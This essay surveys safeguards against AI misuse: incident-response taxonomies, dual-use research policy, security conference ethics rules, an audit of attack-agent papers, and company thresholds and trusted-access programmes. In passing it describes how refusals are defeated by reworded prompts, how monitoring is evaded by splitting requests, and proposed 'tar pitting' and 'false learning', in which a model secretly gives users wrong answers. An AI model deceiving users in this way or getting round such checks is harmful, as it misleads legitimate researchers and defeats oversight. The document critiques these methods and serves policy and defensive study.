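Those 13 documents mostly describe what organisations should do. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, instead studied what people reportedly did after something had gone wrong. They took 9,705 news articles about AI incidents from three public databases, one article for each entry. A language model extracted responses from 6,902 of them. The researchers then compared these responses with the MIT scheme and added nine subcategories. Two of these, incident investigation and training and support, went into existing categories. The other seven formed four new categories:

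- corrective and restrictive actions, such as disabling a feature;
- legal, regulatory and enforcement actions, such as lawsuits, prosecutions and fines;
- financial, economic and market controls, such as compensation or removal from an app store;
- avoidance and denial, in which the responsible organisation rejects blame or declines to act.

In 2023, for example, a breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment details. The Italian data protection authority then ordered OpenAI to temporarily limit its processing of Italian users' data and to report within 20 days what measures it had taken. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy, fixed several of the violations and resumed the service that spring. The MIT scheme has headings for OpenAI's preparations and repairs, but none for the regulator's order that prompted them.

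Legal and regulatory actions appeared in 34 to 45 per cent of the classified records, depending on the database. The MIT scheme omits them because most of its sources advise organisations on measures they can plan, which do not include legal action against themselves. This is a serious omission for misuse, because the new category includes criminal investigations and the dismantling of criminal networks, which act on the attacker without making the model less useful to defenders.

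The other additions are less clear-cut. MIT already lists emergency shutdowns under incident response and bans on high-stakes uses under access management, so the category of restrictions mainly divides existing material more finely, as Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge. Denial isn't a mitigation, since it reduces no risk, but Popchanovska and colleagues include it because it can delay a repair.

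In March 2026, the first version of the paper reported that the new subcategories had increased coverage by 67 per cent. That figure matches the 9,629 labels in the new subcategories divided by the 14,365 in the old ones, so it reflects how often journalists mention things such as lawsuits and investigations. In a later revision, the researchers explain that such shares don't measure growth in the scheme, which went from 23 subcategories to 32. They also changed the title to *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, which is more suitable because the paper doesn't test whether any response worked.

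News reports give a lopsided picture of safeguards because lawsuits are public, while a company can retrain a model or change its monitoring without telling anyone. Early articles also miss repairs and court rulings that come months later. Some of the recorded "responses" weren't actions. In one record about phishing, six of the eight items were advice to readers, such as clicking links only in messages from people they trust.

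The labels also depend on who assigns them. Two people independently labelled 300 records and chose exactly the same set of labels for only 81. Overall, they agreed on 931 of the 1,417 labels that at least one of them had assigned, or 66 per cent. The language model agreed with each person more often than the two people agreed with each other. All three had the names of the subcategories but not the definitions, so the test mostly shows how differently people understand the names. Two departments that receive the same list of safeguards could easily disagree in the same way about which department has to act.

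Xiao, Zou and colleagues also worked from real incidents, but they sorted the ways of making amends to people harmed by AI. They observe that researchers know much less about who initiates these efforts, and how well they work, than about the harms themselves.

### Five practices against extreme misuse

A narrower survey can be more useful to someone choosing safeguards against deliberate attacks. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by a research organisation that studies AI governance, concentrates on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from attackers other than governments. It covers five practices at three levels. They correspond roughly to these parts of the MIT scheme:

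| Practice | GovAI's level | Nearest MIT subcategory | MIT entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Model | Data governance | 57 |
| Post-training techniques | Model | Model alignment; model safety engineering | 9; 38 |
| Monitoring | Deployment | Post-deployment monitoring | 50 |
| Access control | Deployment | Access management | 23 |
| Evaluations before deployment | Governance | Testing and auditing | 127 |

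The first safeguard is filtering, in which the developer removes selected documents, such as those on how to make a virus spread more easily, before training the model on the rest. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) notes that a model can't produce information missing from the filtered data unless later training or the context of a request supplies it. An attacker who already has the right papers could therefore get around the filtering by pasting them into a prompt. Filtering also withholds knowledge from all the model's users, including vaccine researchers. It would work badly for the flaw-finding model, because a model that had never encountered a software flaw would be of little use to maintainers.

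Post-training techniques change how the model responds once it has acquired its general knowledge. In one common method, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. The model can learn to refuse a request for a weapon while still explaining how a vaccine works. This allows finer distinctions than filtering, but the dangerous knowledge may remain in the model, and an attacker may find a wording that gets past the refusal. Some models can't refuse requests. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), biological foundation models, which learn from biological data, have no notion of a user's intent, so controls outside the model have to provide most of the safety.

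Monitoring takes place while people use the model. Software checks requests and answers for signs of misuse, and the developer can block an answer, alert a human reviewer or close the account. The software can also look for patterns over time, since fifty questions from one account may reveal a plan even if each would be harmless alone. Monitoring works only while the developer controls the computers that run the model, so it can't cover a copy that someone has downloaded.

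Access control determines who may use a model and for what purpose. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?* lists identity checks, restrictions on retraining, and access only through the developer's own interface as examples. Trusted access for security teams also belongs in this category. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes tiers ranging from open weights through vetted researchers to closed access. The paper treats access control as the most consequential outside control because it determines whether a developer can enforce the later ones.

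Before deployment, testers evaluate what a model can do and may also try to defeat its safeguards. GovAI places these evaluations at the governance level because the results inform the conditions of release and the design of the other safeguards. Evaluations can't stop an attacker by themselves, but developers need them to know which of the other four practices a model requires.

How a scheme classifies a safeguard can affect who carries it out. GovAI treats filtering as a change to the model, and *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, groups it with other ways of limiting a model's knowledge. The MIT scheme puts removing harmful content under data governance, next to user privacy and legal compliance. A company that followed the MIT headings could easily give the job to its compliance staff, who may know little about which biology papers are dangerous.

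GovAI's narrow focus also leaves out some safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides technical safeguards into those for building safer models, those for controlling them in use, and those for monitoring the wider world afterwards. The last group, which includes tools for detecting AI-written content and tracing its origin, matters a great deal for fraud and propaganda because they cause harm after the output has left the developer's service.

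Safeguards can themselves be dual-use. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* also sorts them by stage, but to assess how easily someone could use them for censorship. Only organisations with a lot of money and expertise can change the training data and retrain a model from scratch. Controls added while a model is running need far less of both and are easy to modify, so the safeguards that are easiest for a developer to install may also be the easiest for a censor to adapt.

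### Sorting by the stage of an attack

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) sorts safeguards by the step of an attack each one interrupts. The attacks it covers are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. For such a campaign to work, someone must build a suitable model, the propagandist must gain access to it, the messages must reach people, and those people must believe them.

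Different actors can intervene at each step. While models are being built, developers can make them more truthful and governments can control access to specialised chips. AI providers can then restrict who uses the finished model. Social media platforms can work with AI providers to identify AI-written posts, or require proof that an account belongs to a real person. Schools and other institutions can teach people to judge what they read.

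This arrangement makes gaps easy to find. For example, if propagandists can download an open-weight model, restrictions by AI providers won't stop them, so platforms and schools have to do more. The MIT scheme has no obvious place for teaching the public or for a platform's checks on its users, because its sources mainly address organisations that build or deploy the most capable models.

Sorting by stage works less well for safeguards that apply to several kinds of attack. An identity check might help against propaganda, phishing and hacking, so it would have to appear in all three lists. The stages can also become outdated. Goldstein and colleagues wrote about models that generated text for people to distribute. An AI agent can now write messages, post them and reply to readers, which merges steps that once gave defenders separate chances to intervene.

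### Asking experts what would work

These ways of sorting safeguards don't show which ones are worth having. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts on that question, in fields including AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction and discrimination. The experts judged whether each of 27 measures from a literature review would effectively reduce risk in four areas and whether it was technically feasible.

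Eight measures did well in all four areas. Between 70 and 91 per cent of experts, depending on the area, agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective. Between 62 and 87 per cent said the same of independent audits of models before deployment, and 66 to 75 per cent of whistleblower protections. Risk assessments before deployment also ranked near the top. Almost all the experts (98 per cent) considered both incident reporting and independent audits technically feasible, but the usual obstacles to incident reporting are commercial secrecy and fear of lawsuits, which better technology can't remove.

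The experts' ratings differ sharply from the MIT counts. Whistleblower protection accounts for ten of the 831 mitigations and incident reporting for 30, yet the experts rated both among the highest. Setting priorities by these counts would probably put both well below risk management, a term many experts in the earlier questionnaire didn't recognise.

Expert agreement is better evidence of a safeguard's value than how often it is proposed, but it is still opinion. Few of the experts have probably been able to compare results from several AI companies that tried the same measure. They may also have had different versions of it in mind, as people do with red teaming. An audit, for example, could involve a month of full access or an afternoon reviewing the company's own test results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that evidence on how well safeguards work in varied real-world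 uses is limited, and that developers differ widely in how much they disclose.

### Surveys and frameworks that copy each other

The MIT survey of safeguards isn't independent of governments. NIST's profile, British government guidance, the draft European code and a Californian bill supplied 399 of its 831 mitigations, or 48 per cent. The documented influence here runs from frameworks to the survey, so a government whose framework matches the survey has less reason to be reassured than if the survey were independent.

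The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, from which the survey drew 170 mitigations, includes six processes that many leading AI companies had already committed to in July 2023. A company that compared its policy with the MIT scheme could therefore find that the two agree partly because companies' own promises helped to shape the scheme. Saeri and colleagues also suggest that regulators use the scheme to turn general duties into more precise criteria. If a regulator did so and a later survey counted the resulting rules, the same proposal would seem to have gained support, even though nobody had learned anything new about whether it worked.

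The surveys also overlap with one another. The 13 documents in the MIT collection include the study by Uuk and colleagues and the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Popchanovska and colleagues have more independent material, because a court or regulator may act without consulting any list of recommended safeguards. But they gave their language model the names of the MIT subcategories as labels, so it isn't surprising that most of the labels it assigned came from that scheme.

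A systematic review would make the selection of documents fairer, but it would still include the official texts and the papers that borrow from them. Evidence of whether safeguards work has to come from other sources. Popchanovska and colleagues propose linking each recorded response to what happened next, such as whether similar incidents recurred and how long the harm lasted.

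## Rules for researchers and publication venues

Academics build many of the attack tools listed in surveys of misuse, and they usually publish how the tools work. Research funders, conferences and journals set most of the rules for this work, and such rules have existed longest in biology.

### Dual-use research of concern

US policy has used the term "dual-use research of concern" for life-science research that others could directly misapply to cause serious harm, a definition similar to the Fink Report's. A 2014 policy made institutions and researchers responsible for identifying and managing the risks of such work, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences DURC* (2024). The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) merged that policy with two others, from 2012 and 2017. The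 merged policy's first category covered work that combined a listed pathogen or toxin with a listed result, such as making the agent spread more easily, as the University of California's *Category 1 and Category 2 Research* explains.

The 2024 policy no longer applies. On 20 July 2026 the White House replaced it with the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The ban covers work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. It applies to any biological agent, so researchers can no longer settle the question by checking a list of agents. Work that might produce one of the outcomes can still receive money after a review, which has four steps:

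1. The lead researcher decides whether the project might meet the definition and attests to this in writing.
2. If it might, a panel at the researcher's institution, with at least five life-science experts, helps to analyse the risks and benefits.
3. The funding agency checks the attestations and looks for cases that researchers missed.
4. A single independent body for the whole government reviews these proposals and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.

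Researchers whose work unexpectedly appears to meet the definition must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Those who fail to report it can lose up to five years of federal life-science funding. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their panels. A suspension of potentially dangerous work under a 2025 executive order continues until agencies have issued their guidance and the new reviews are in place.

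ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary by the federal health-emergency agency, calls the policy "a single, clear standard". But even some scientists who support tighter regulation fear that the policy's vague wording will complicate the rules, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The American microbiologists' society ASM objects that stopping work in such broad categories would hinder the response to future outbreaks, as reported in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

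The policy hardly restricts AI. It doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even research that designs new biological agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern is involved. The 2024 policy had also left computational work to voluntary guidance. Under the new policy, a US laboratory could use federal money to train a model that designs a more transmissible virus, but not to make the virus. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a government group will monitor AI in biology instead.

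### The categories applied to language models

The seven outcomes in the 2026 policy follow a 2007 list from the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity almost word for word. Grinbaum and Adomaitis had already adapted the 2007 list to generative AI, so readers can compare their version directly with the current US rules.

| Outcome in biology | Counterpart for language models |
|---|---|
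| Makes an agent more harmful | Persuasive disinformation, deepfakes and stronger cyberattacks |
| Disrupts immunity or a vaccine | Models that outpace watermarks, fact-checking and other countermeasures |
| Resists treatment or evades detection | Unpredictable or undetectable behaviour, and weak protection against copying |
| Makes an agent more stable or easier to spread | Disguised malicious code, and harmful text produced faster than people can control |
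| Changes which hosts it can infect | Low costs that let more people misuse models |
| Makes a population more susceptible | Growing dependence on AI-generated content |
| Creates a new agent or revives an extinct one | New kinds of harm, and known attacks put to new uses |

Some of these counterparts match only loosely. The fifth biological outcome is about who can become a victim, whereas the AI version is about who can become an attacker. More seriously, the biological categories pick out a small number of experiments from a large field, while the adapted ones seem to include nearly every capable language model. Grinbaum and Adomaitis accept this and classify language-model research in general as dual-use research of concern, though they add that this need not mean banning it. But a category that covers the whole field can't help a reviewer decide which projects need extra scrutiny.

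Their recommendations are more specific:

- test models for deliberate abuse with standard benchmarks, and for unintended harm with independent human testers;
- publish the test results alongside the model;
- check training data for bias and quality;
- add watermarks that users don't notice but that others can easily detect;
- avoid filtering so heavily that the model's language becomes bland;
- agree how developers, companies and users share responsibility for harm.

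Developers could do most of this without the biological categories. Grinbaum and Adomaitis themselves consider the label's symbolic value important, because it would show that politicians recognise how much language models affect society.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Reviewers of a biology grant application can ask what the proposed experiment is likely to produce, but a language model has no particular purpose. Grinbaum and Adomaitis cite an analysis that identified 21 types of harm from language models, but they find the benefits difficult to quantify, which makes it hard to weigh them against the harms.

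A laboratory can keep a dangerous virus behind locked doors, and someone who wants to recreate it from a published paper needs equipment and skill. A generative model is a file that anyone can copy for almost nothing once its developer publishes it, and it supplies some of the skill a user would otherwise need. However, few organisations can afford to train a leading model from scratch, so regulators have fewer developers to watch than Grinbaum and Adomaitis feared in 2023, when they emphasised how cheaply individuals could reproduce one.

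The biggest difference between biology and generative AI is funding. The biological rules work because a government can refuse to fund a project, but private companies pay for most generative AI development. Grinbaum and Adomaitis admit that any such framework for AI would lack "teeth". The biological rules also have a gap for privately funded research, because the 2026 policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow equivalent procedures, though officials will consider extending controls to private research.

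Earlier US biology guidelines asked scientists to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible" across fourteen categories of damage. Grinbaum and Adomaitis think such wording is one reason the guidelines had no lasting impact on science. The 2026 policy is better because it excludes outcomes that experts would consider technically possible but highly unlikely, and rules for AI could do the same.

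AI researchers could also assess the risk of misuse at the same stages as biologists, who have to assess a project before it begins and again when the results change. Most AI research has no equivalent assessment, so conference reviewers are often the first outsiders to ask about misuse, by which time the researchers have already built the tool.

### What conferences required in 2026

Conferences can reject papers regardless of who funded the research, so they have some influence that a public funder lacks. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito of TU Wien compared the 2026 ethics rules of six security conferences. In the table, R means required, C means conditional or encouraged, and a dash means they found no such rule.

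| Rule | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P | IEEE EuroS&P | ACM CCS | NDSS | ACM AsiaCCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ethics section | R | R | – | C | C | – |
| Analysis of who is affected | R | – | – | C | – | – |
| Analysis of benefits and harms | R | C | R | C | R | – |
| Mitigations | R | C | – | C | C | – |
| Discussion of misuse | C | – | – | C | – | – |
| Ethics-board review | C | C | – | C | C | – |
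| Telling vendors about flaws | C | C | – | C | C | – |

All six conferences reserve the right to reject papers that don't comply. But none requires every author to discuss how someone else might misuse the work, even though so many papers in the field describe attacks. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS give only a sentence or two on ethics, so authors have to guess what reviewers want.

USENIX Security has the strictest rules. Its 2025 guidelines only "encouraged" authors to consider everyone their work might affect. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) notes that for 2026, every submission needed this analysis on a dedicated page. Authors must also weigh the harms, explain why they went ahead, and describe their mitigations or list the risks they left unmitigated. An author can therefore comply by admitting that nothing prevents misuse. These rules have also influenced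 ACM CCS, which refers its own authors to them for details.

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, deals more directly with release. Its checklist for authors includes a question about whether the paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of models or data with a high risk of misuse, such as pretrained language models, image generators and datasets scraped from the internet. The guidance suggests usage rules, restricted access or safety filters. NeurIPS recognizes that effective safeguards are difficult to provide and asks authors to make a good-faith effort. Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, so the question encourages them to consider safeguards but doesn't guarantee that any exist.

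### An audit of 54 papers on attack agents

Happe and Cito also examined how researchers had been reporting ethics. They audited the 54 papers on autonomous attack agents that they had found through a database and a citation search. The sample includes their own work. They assessed each paper on 11 dimensions. Ten matched the conferences' rules, and the eleventh was whether the paper considered the effect of future AI models. Happe coded the papers, two language models coded them again, and both researchers reviewed the disagreements.

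The table gives the number of papers that addressed nine of the dimensions.

| Dimension | Fully | Partly |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics statement | 20 | 17 |
| People affected, and their benefits | 30 | 24 |
| Benefits and harms | 4 | 20 |
| Dual use | 19 | 12 |
| Effect of future models | 2 | 7 |
| Protection of the experiment | 18 | 31 |
| Ethics-board review (relevant to 10 papers) | 0 | 1 |
| Telling vendors about new flaws (relevant to 1 paper) | 1 | 0 |
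| Advice for defenders | 4 | 13 |

The main finding is that 31 papers (57 per cent) recognised dual use, but only eight (15 per cent) reported a concrete countermeasure. Happe and Cito counted three kinds of countermeasure: reporting flaws, withholding or restricting the tool for security reasons, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers.

By contrast, 49 papers (91 per cent) described how the researchers had protected the experiment, for example by running the agent in an isolated network or having a person approve its commands. These measures stop the agent from damaging other systems during the study, but they do not prevent a criminal from downloading it later and removing the restrictions.

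Of the 54 papers, 21 (39 per cent) published their code, and six more published attack prompts without the full code. Four withheld the code or restricted access explicitly for security reasons, and 23 didn't mention whether the code was available. Some researchers also bypassed the safeguards of the models they used, and none of their papers mentioned reporting this to the developers.

The four-to-one gap depends on what counts as a countermeasure. If general advice such as "keep systems patched" counts, about a third of the papers included a countermeasure and the gap falls to roughly two to one. There is a good case for counting such advice, because most of these agents use known attacks that ordinary precautions can stop. In their most generous calculation, Happe and Cito assume that researchers who didn't mention whether their code was available withheld it to prevent abuse, and that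 protecting the laboratory shows awareness of dual use. On those assumptions, researchers recognised the risk in 52 papers and acted on it in 38. The audit covers only what researchers wrote down, so some may have taken precautions they didn't report.

In 39 of the papers, researchers justified their work by citing the shortage of penetration testers or the wish to "democratize" security. A tool that lets people with little training test a network also lets them attack one, yet only 17 papers listed attackers among the people affected.

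Ethics boards are unlikely to close the gap. They usually protect people who take part in a study, and a study in which an agent attacks an isolated laboratory network has no participants. Happe and Cito found nine papers that could have benefited from an ethics review but did not disclose one. In four of these, the experiments reached a dedicated test system over the public internet, where an accident could have affected other people.

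Most of the 54 papers predate the 2026 rules, so the audit provides a baseline but can't show whether the rules work. Only 37 per cent had the separate ethics section that USENIX Security and IEEE S&P now require. That figure will probably rise quickly, since adding a section is easy, but Happe and Cito expect the gap to persist because authors can satisfy most of the rules by describing who might suffer harm. They want conferences to ask authors which concrete steps prevent the harm and what residual harm they accept. Repeating the audit on papers submitted under the new rules would test Happe and Cito's prediction, particularly if it also covered similar papers from venues with weaker rules.

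### Whether to publish attack tools

Security staff can run a published attack agent against their own network and fix the weaknesses it finds. Other researchers can check whether the agent works as well as its creators say and develop ways to detect it. Grinbaum and Adomaitis also warn that less established researchers may struggle to comply with strict dual-use rules. Only one of the 54 papers reported a new vulnerability, so experienced attackers would have learned little from the rest.

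Inexperienced attackers might gain much more, because a working agent reduces the labour and skill they need to carry out a known attack. Happe and Cito also point out that an agent becomes more dangerous as the models behind it improve, even if its creators never update it. An agent that failed at most tasks in 2024 might succeed at many of them with a 2026 model. Poor test results are therefore weak evidence that a release is safe, but only two of the papers acknowledged that better models would make abuse more likely or more harmful.

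Researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the vendor first and publish after a patch is ready. This works because one organisation can fix the flaw. Nobody can patch every system that an AI attack agent might target, so there is no obvious date on which releasing the agent becomes safe.

The usual compromise is staged or gated release. In a staged release, researchers publish the paper first and the code later, which gives defenders time to prepare. In a gated release, they share the code only with people they have vetted. AI companies make similar choices when they release models. The H5N1 bird flu research of 2012 is a precedent for delay. Restrictions on its publication lasted a few months and ended after the original article was revised.

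Both approaches have drawbacks. Other researchers can't easily reproduce results without the code, and someone has to decide who counts as a legitimate user. Vetting takes time that a small university group may not have, and applicants without a well-known employer may be at a disadvantage. The protection is also limited because one approved user can leak the code and a skilled attacker may be able to rebuild the agent from a detailed paper.

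Conferences encourage both caution and openness. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* for 2025 introduced new ethics guidelines and a policy that authors should make their results public or explain why they can't. Slides from a University of Edinburgh course set a more balanced standard, in which authors justify doing the research and, separately, publishing it.

Restricting access seems most worthwhile for a working agent that an unskilled person could point at a new target. It shouldn't replace advice to defenders, who need to know about the attack whether or not the code is public. In the audit, 41 per cent of the papers that released code or prompts reported some countermeasure, including general advice, compared with 26 per cent of those that didn't. A conference could easily ask for advice to defenders in every attack paper, since it takes a page or two and gives attackers little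 they can use.

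## Safeguards and access rules at AI companies

An AI company that runs a model on its own computers has much more control over it than a conference has over an attack tool that researchers have already published, because the company can refuse requests, close accounts and reserve some abilities for approved users. The leading companies describe when they will do this in safety frameworks, which are published policies on severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR (a nonprofit that tests AI models), lists features these policies share, including a timetable for testing, conditions for halting development, and internal and external oversight.

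According to the Frontier Model Forum, the frameworks typically work in two stages. A developer first tests whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the residual risk is acceptable.

### From a danger to a release decision

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a good example because the company described most of the steps. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI warned that criminals could use the model to break into well-protected systems, or that the model could do so itself without permission.

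The rules for such a model come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which has a High and a Critical threshold. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can do either of the following:

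- find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help;
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and ran more tests. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model's training data had contaminated this result, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a malicious file.

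OpenAI concluded that Astra was the first of its models to cross the threshold. It delayed parts of the development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. These include training the model to refuse harmful requests, using software to check conversations for abuse, and setting stricter limits for accounts that look risky. When testers used tricks to get help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

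Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing that the model had reached the Critical level (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

The threshold clearly affected what OpenAI did, since it delayed work on a valuable product. The decision to release Astra is harder to assess. OpenAI judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but its announcement didn't estimate the remaining risk or say what level would have been too high. Outsiders could repeat some of the tests to dispute the claim that Astra crossed the threshold, but they have no comparable way to dispute the release decision.

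### How three companies set their thresholds

OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons at meaningful help for a novice who wants to create a known threat. It measures this help against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework.

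An earlier version of Anthropic's policy similarly required stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-3 covered both misuse of the model and theft of its parameters. Anthropic based the rule on the offence–defence balance, arguing that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to cause damage with these weapons and that there was no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to compensate. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme.

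That earlier policy had no formal threshold for hacking. Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability that it would investigate further and mentioned tiered access as a possible response.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and is organised differently from earlier ones. It begins with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by a roadmap for the company's own safety work and rules for risk reports, including outside review. The notes on safety levels such as ASL-3 are now in an appendix. When Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy in February, it said it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The Center for AI Safety has criticised the company for dropping its unilateral pause commitments that month. Risk reports can describe a model's dangers in more detail than a threshold can, but they make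 it harder for outsiders to show that a company has broken its own rule.

Google DeepMind defines its thresholds by the resulting harm, so its staff have to estimate how attackers would use a model and how well defences would work before deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI can decide this by testing the model's abilities, and consider attackers and defences afterwards.

### The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy

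The companies' safeguards are more alike than their thresholds. By July 2025, every member of the Frontier Model Forum, including these three, mentioned refusal training and automated monitoring in its framework, but the frameworks did not specify which techniques suited biological risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) tries to specify them. The Forum consulted its own experts and outside experts in biosafety and biosecurity, but it doesn't name them or say how many there were.

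The taxonomy covers only severe, large-scale misuse, such as the creation and use of a biological weapon. It groups 21 safeguards by function.

| Function | Example | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limit what the model knows | Remove instructions for engineering viruses from the training data | The same knowledge can help vaccine researchers |
| Shape how it responds | Train it to refuse requests for weapons | Reworded prompts or further training can defeat refusals |
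| Detect misuse and intervene | Check requests and answers automatically | Users can split a plan into harmless-looking steps |
| Control access | Verify users' identities | Criminals can use stolen identities |
| Support other people's defences | Help companies screen orders for DNA | Not every DNA company screens its orders |

The Forum also classifies safeguards by whether they apply to the model itself, the system around it, or society. Its earlier report, *Frontier Mitigations*, uses the same five functions but also covers hacking and dangerous autonomous behaviour. That report describes the practices of the Forum's own members, so its agreement with their frameworks is hardly independent evidence.

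Some of the proposed safeguards involve deceiving users. In "false learning", a developer trains the model on plausible but wrong instructions for making a weapon. In "tar pitting", the system detects suspected misuse and secretly gives slow, useless or incorrect answers. The Forum calls both methods experimental and warns that they could mislead legitimate researchers. Both seem to us a poor choice for dual-use science, because a vaccine researcher who suspected a model of giving wrong answers on purpose would have to check everything it said.

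Ordinary refusals can also make misuse harder to see because, as the Forum points out, an attacker who is refused may switch to other methods. A developer might sometimes learn more by monitoring the person for a while, but this is only sensible if the answers given in the meantime are harmless.

The Forum leaves six of the 21 safeguards mainly to society:

- screening orders for DNA and RNA;
- checking the customers of companies that sell specialised equipment or hold sensitive biological data;
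- vetting people who work with dangerous pathogens;
- overseeing automated laboratories;
- controlling exports;
- sharing information about threats.

AI companies don't control the physical materials for a weapon, but they can report suspicious activity and help improve screening. The Forum's strongest reason for relying on the rest of society is that a company's safeguards apply only to its own models. As training gets cheaper, another developer may release an equally capable model with no safeguards. A DNA company that screens its orders might still stop someone who uses that model to try to make a weapon.

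The taxonomy doesn't rank the safeguards or recommend a combination, because researchers are still working out how to measure their resistance to attack, so we would treat it as a checklist. It draws on earlier surveys and guidance. Its definition of a technical safeguard follows one from the UK's AI Security Institute, and its description of data filtering cites a report by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. It also cites METR's comparison for what member companies had promised, and NIST's draft guidelines for the trade-offs between safety, cost and privacy.

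### Trusted access at Anthropic

In July 2025, the Forum still classed identity checks on users as an experimental or proposed technique. A year later, both Anthropic and OpenAI were limiting some capabilities to approved users. This approach, called trusted access, follows more directly from dual use than any other safeguard. A software maintainer and a criminal may send the same request for an exploit, so the developer needs to know who is asking and why.

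Anthropic applied this idea to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It withheld the model from the public, citing a leap in hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so they could secure their software. Mozilla's Firefox fixes came from this model. FIS, which runs technology for banks, uses Glasswing to test Anthropic's most advanced models against its own systems.

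An outside review by the research group Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), gives the decision some support. It found that Mythos made a real jump in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. This is a reason for caution, because attackers need exploits more than defenders do.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. Anthropic says Fable and Mythos have the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, particularly for hacking and biology. At launch, these safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. This is less restrictive than a refusal because a maintainer may still get a useful answer. A criminal gets only the weaker model's help, so if that model was already public, Fable adds almost no marginal risk for those requests. However, the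 method depends on recognising risky requests, and it also denies the stronger model to maintainers with the most difficult flaws, who need it most.

Anthropic has published less than OpenAI about how an organisation qualifies for access. On its help page *Covered Models*, Anthropic tells customers to ask their account team about models with limited availability. This is probably easy for a large customer, but an unpaid maintainer of an open-source program may not have an account team.

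### OpenAI's programme for defenders

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. It then added tiers for people willing to provide more evidence that they defend computer systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Action Plan* states its main principle, which is that vetting, security and monitoring should be stronger for more powerful or permissive abilities.

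The two current tiers date from August, when The Stack reported on them in *OpenAI rolls out new access levels*. Daybreak Blue gives security teams OpenAI's general models with safeguards adjusted for authorised defensive work. Daybreak Red adds models trained specially for security and allows offensive work, such as attacking a system with its owner's permission. In *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, OpenAI advises most companies to start with Blue and requires separate approval for Red.

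Individuals can apply for Blue if they are at least 18. OpenAI reviews each application and considers the applicant's identity, trustworthiness, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely, as well as the risks. Applicants must also meet its account-security requirements. OpenAI lists identity verification and hardware security keys among the items to check. These keys are small physical devices used to log in, and they make it much harder to take over an approved account with a stolen password.

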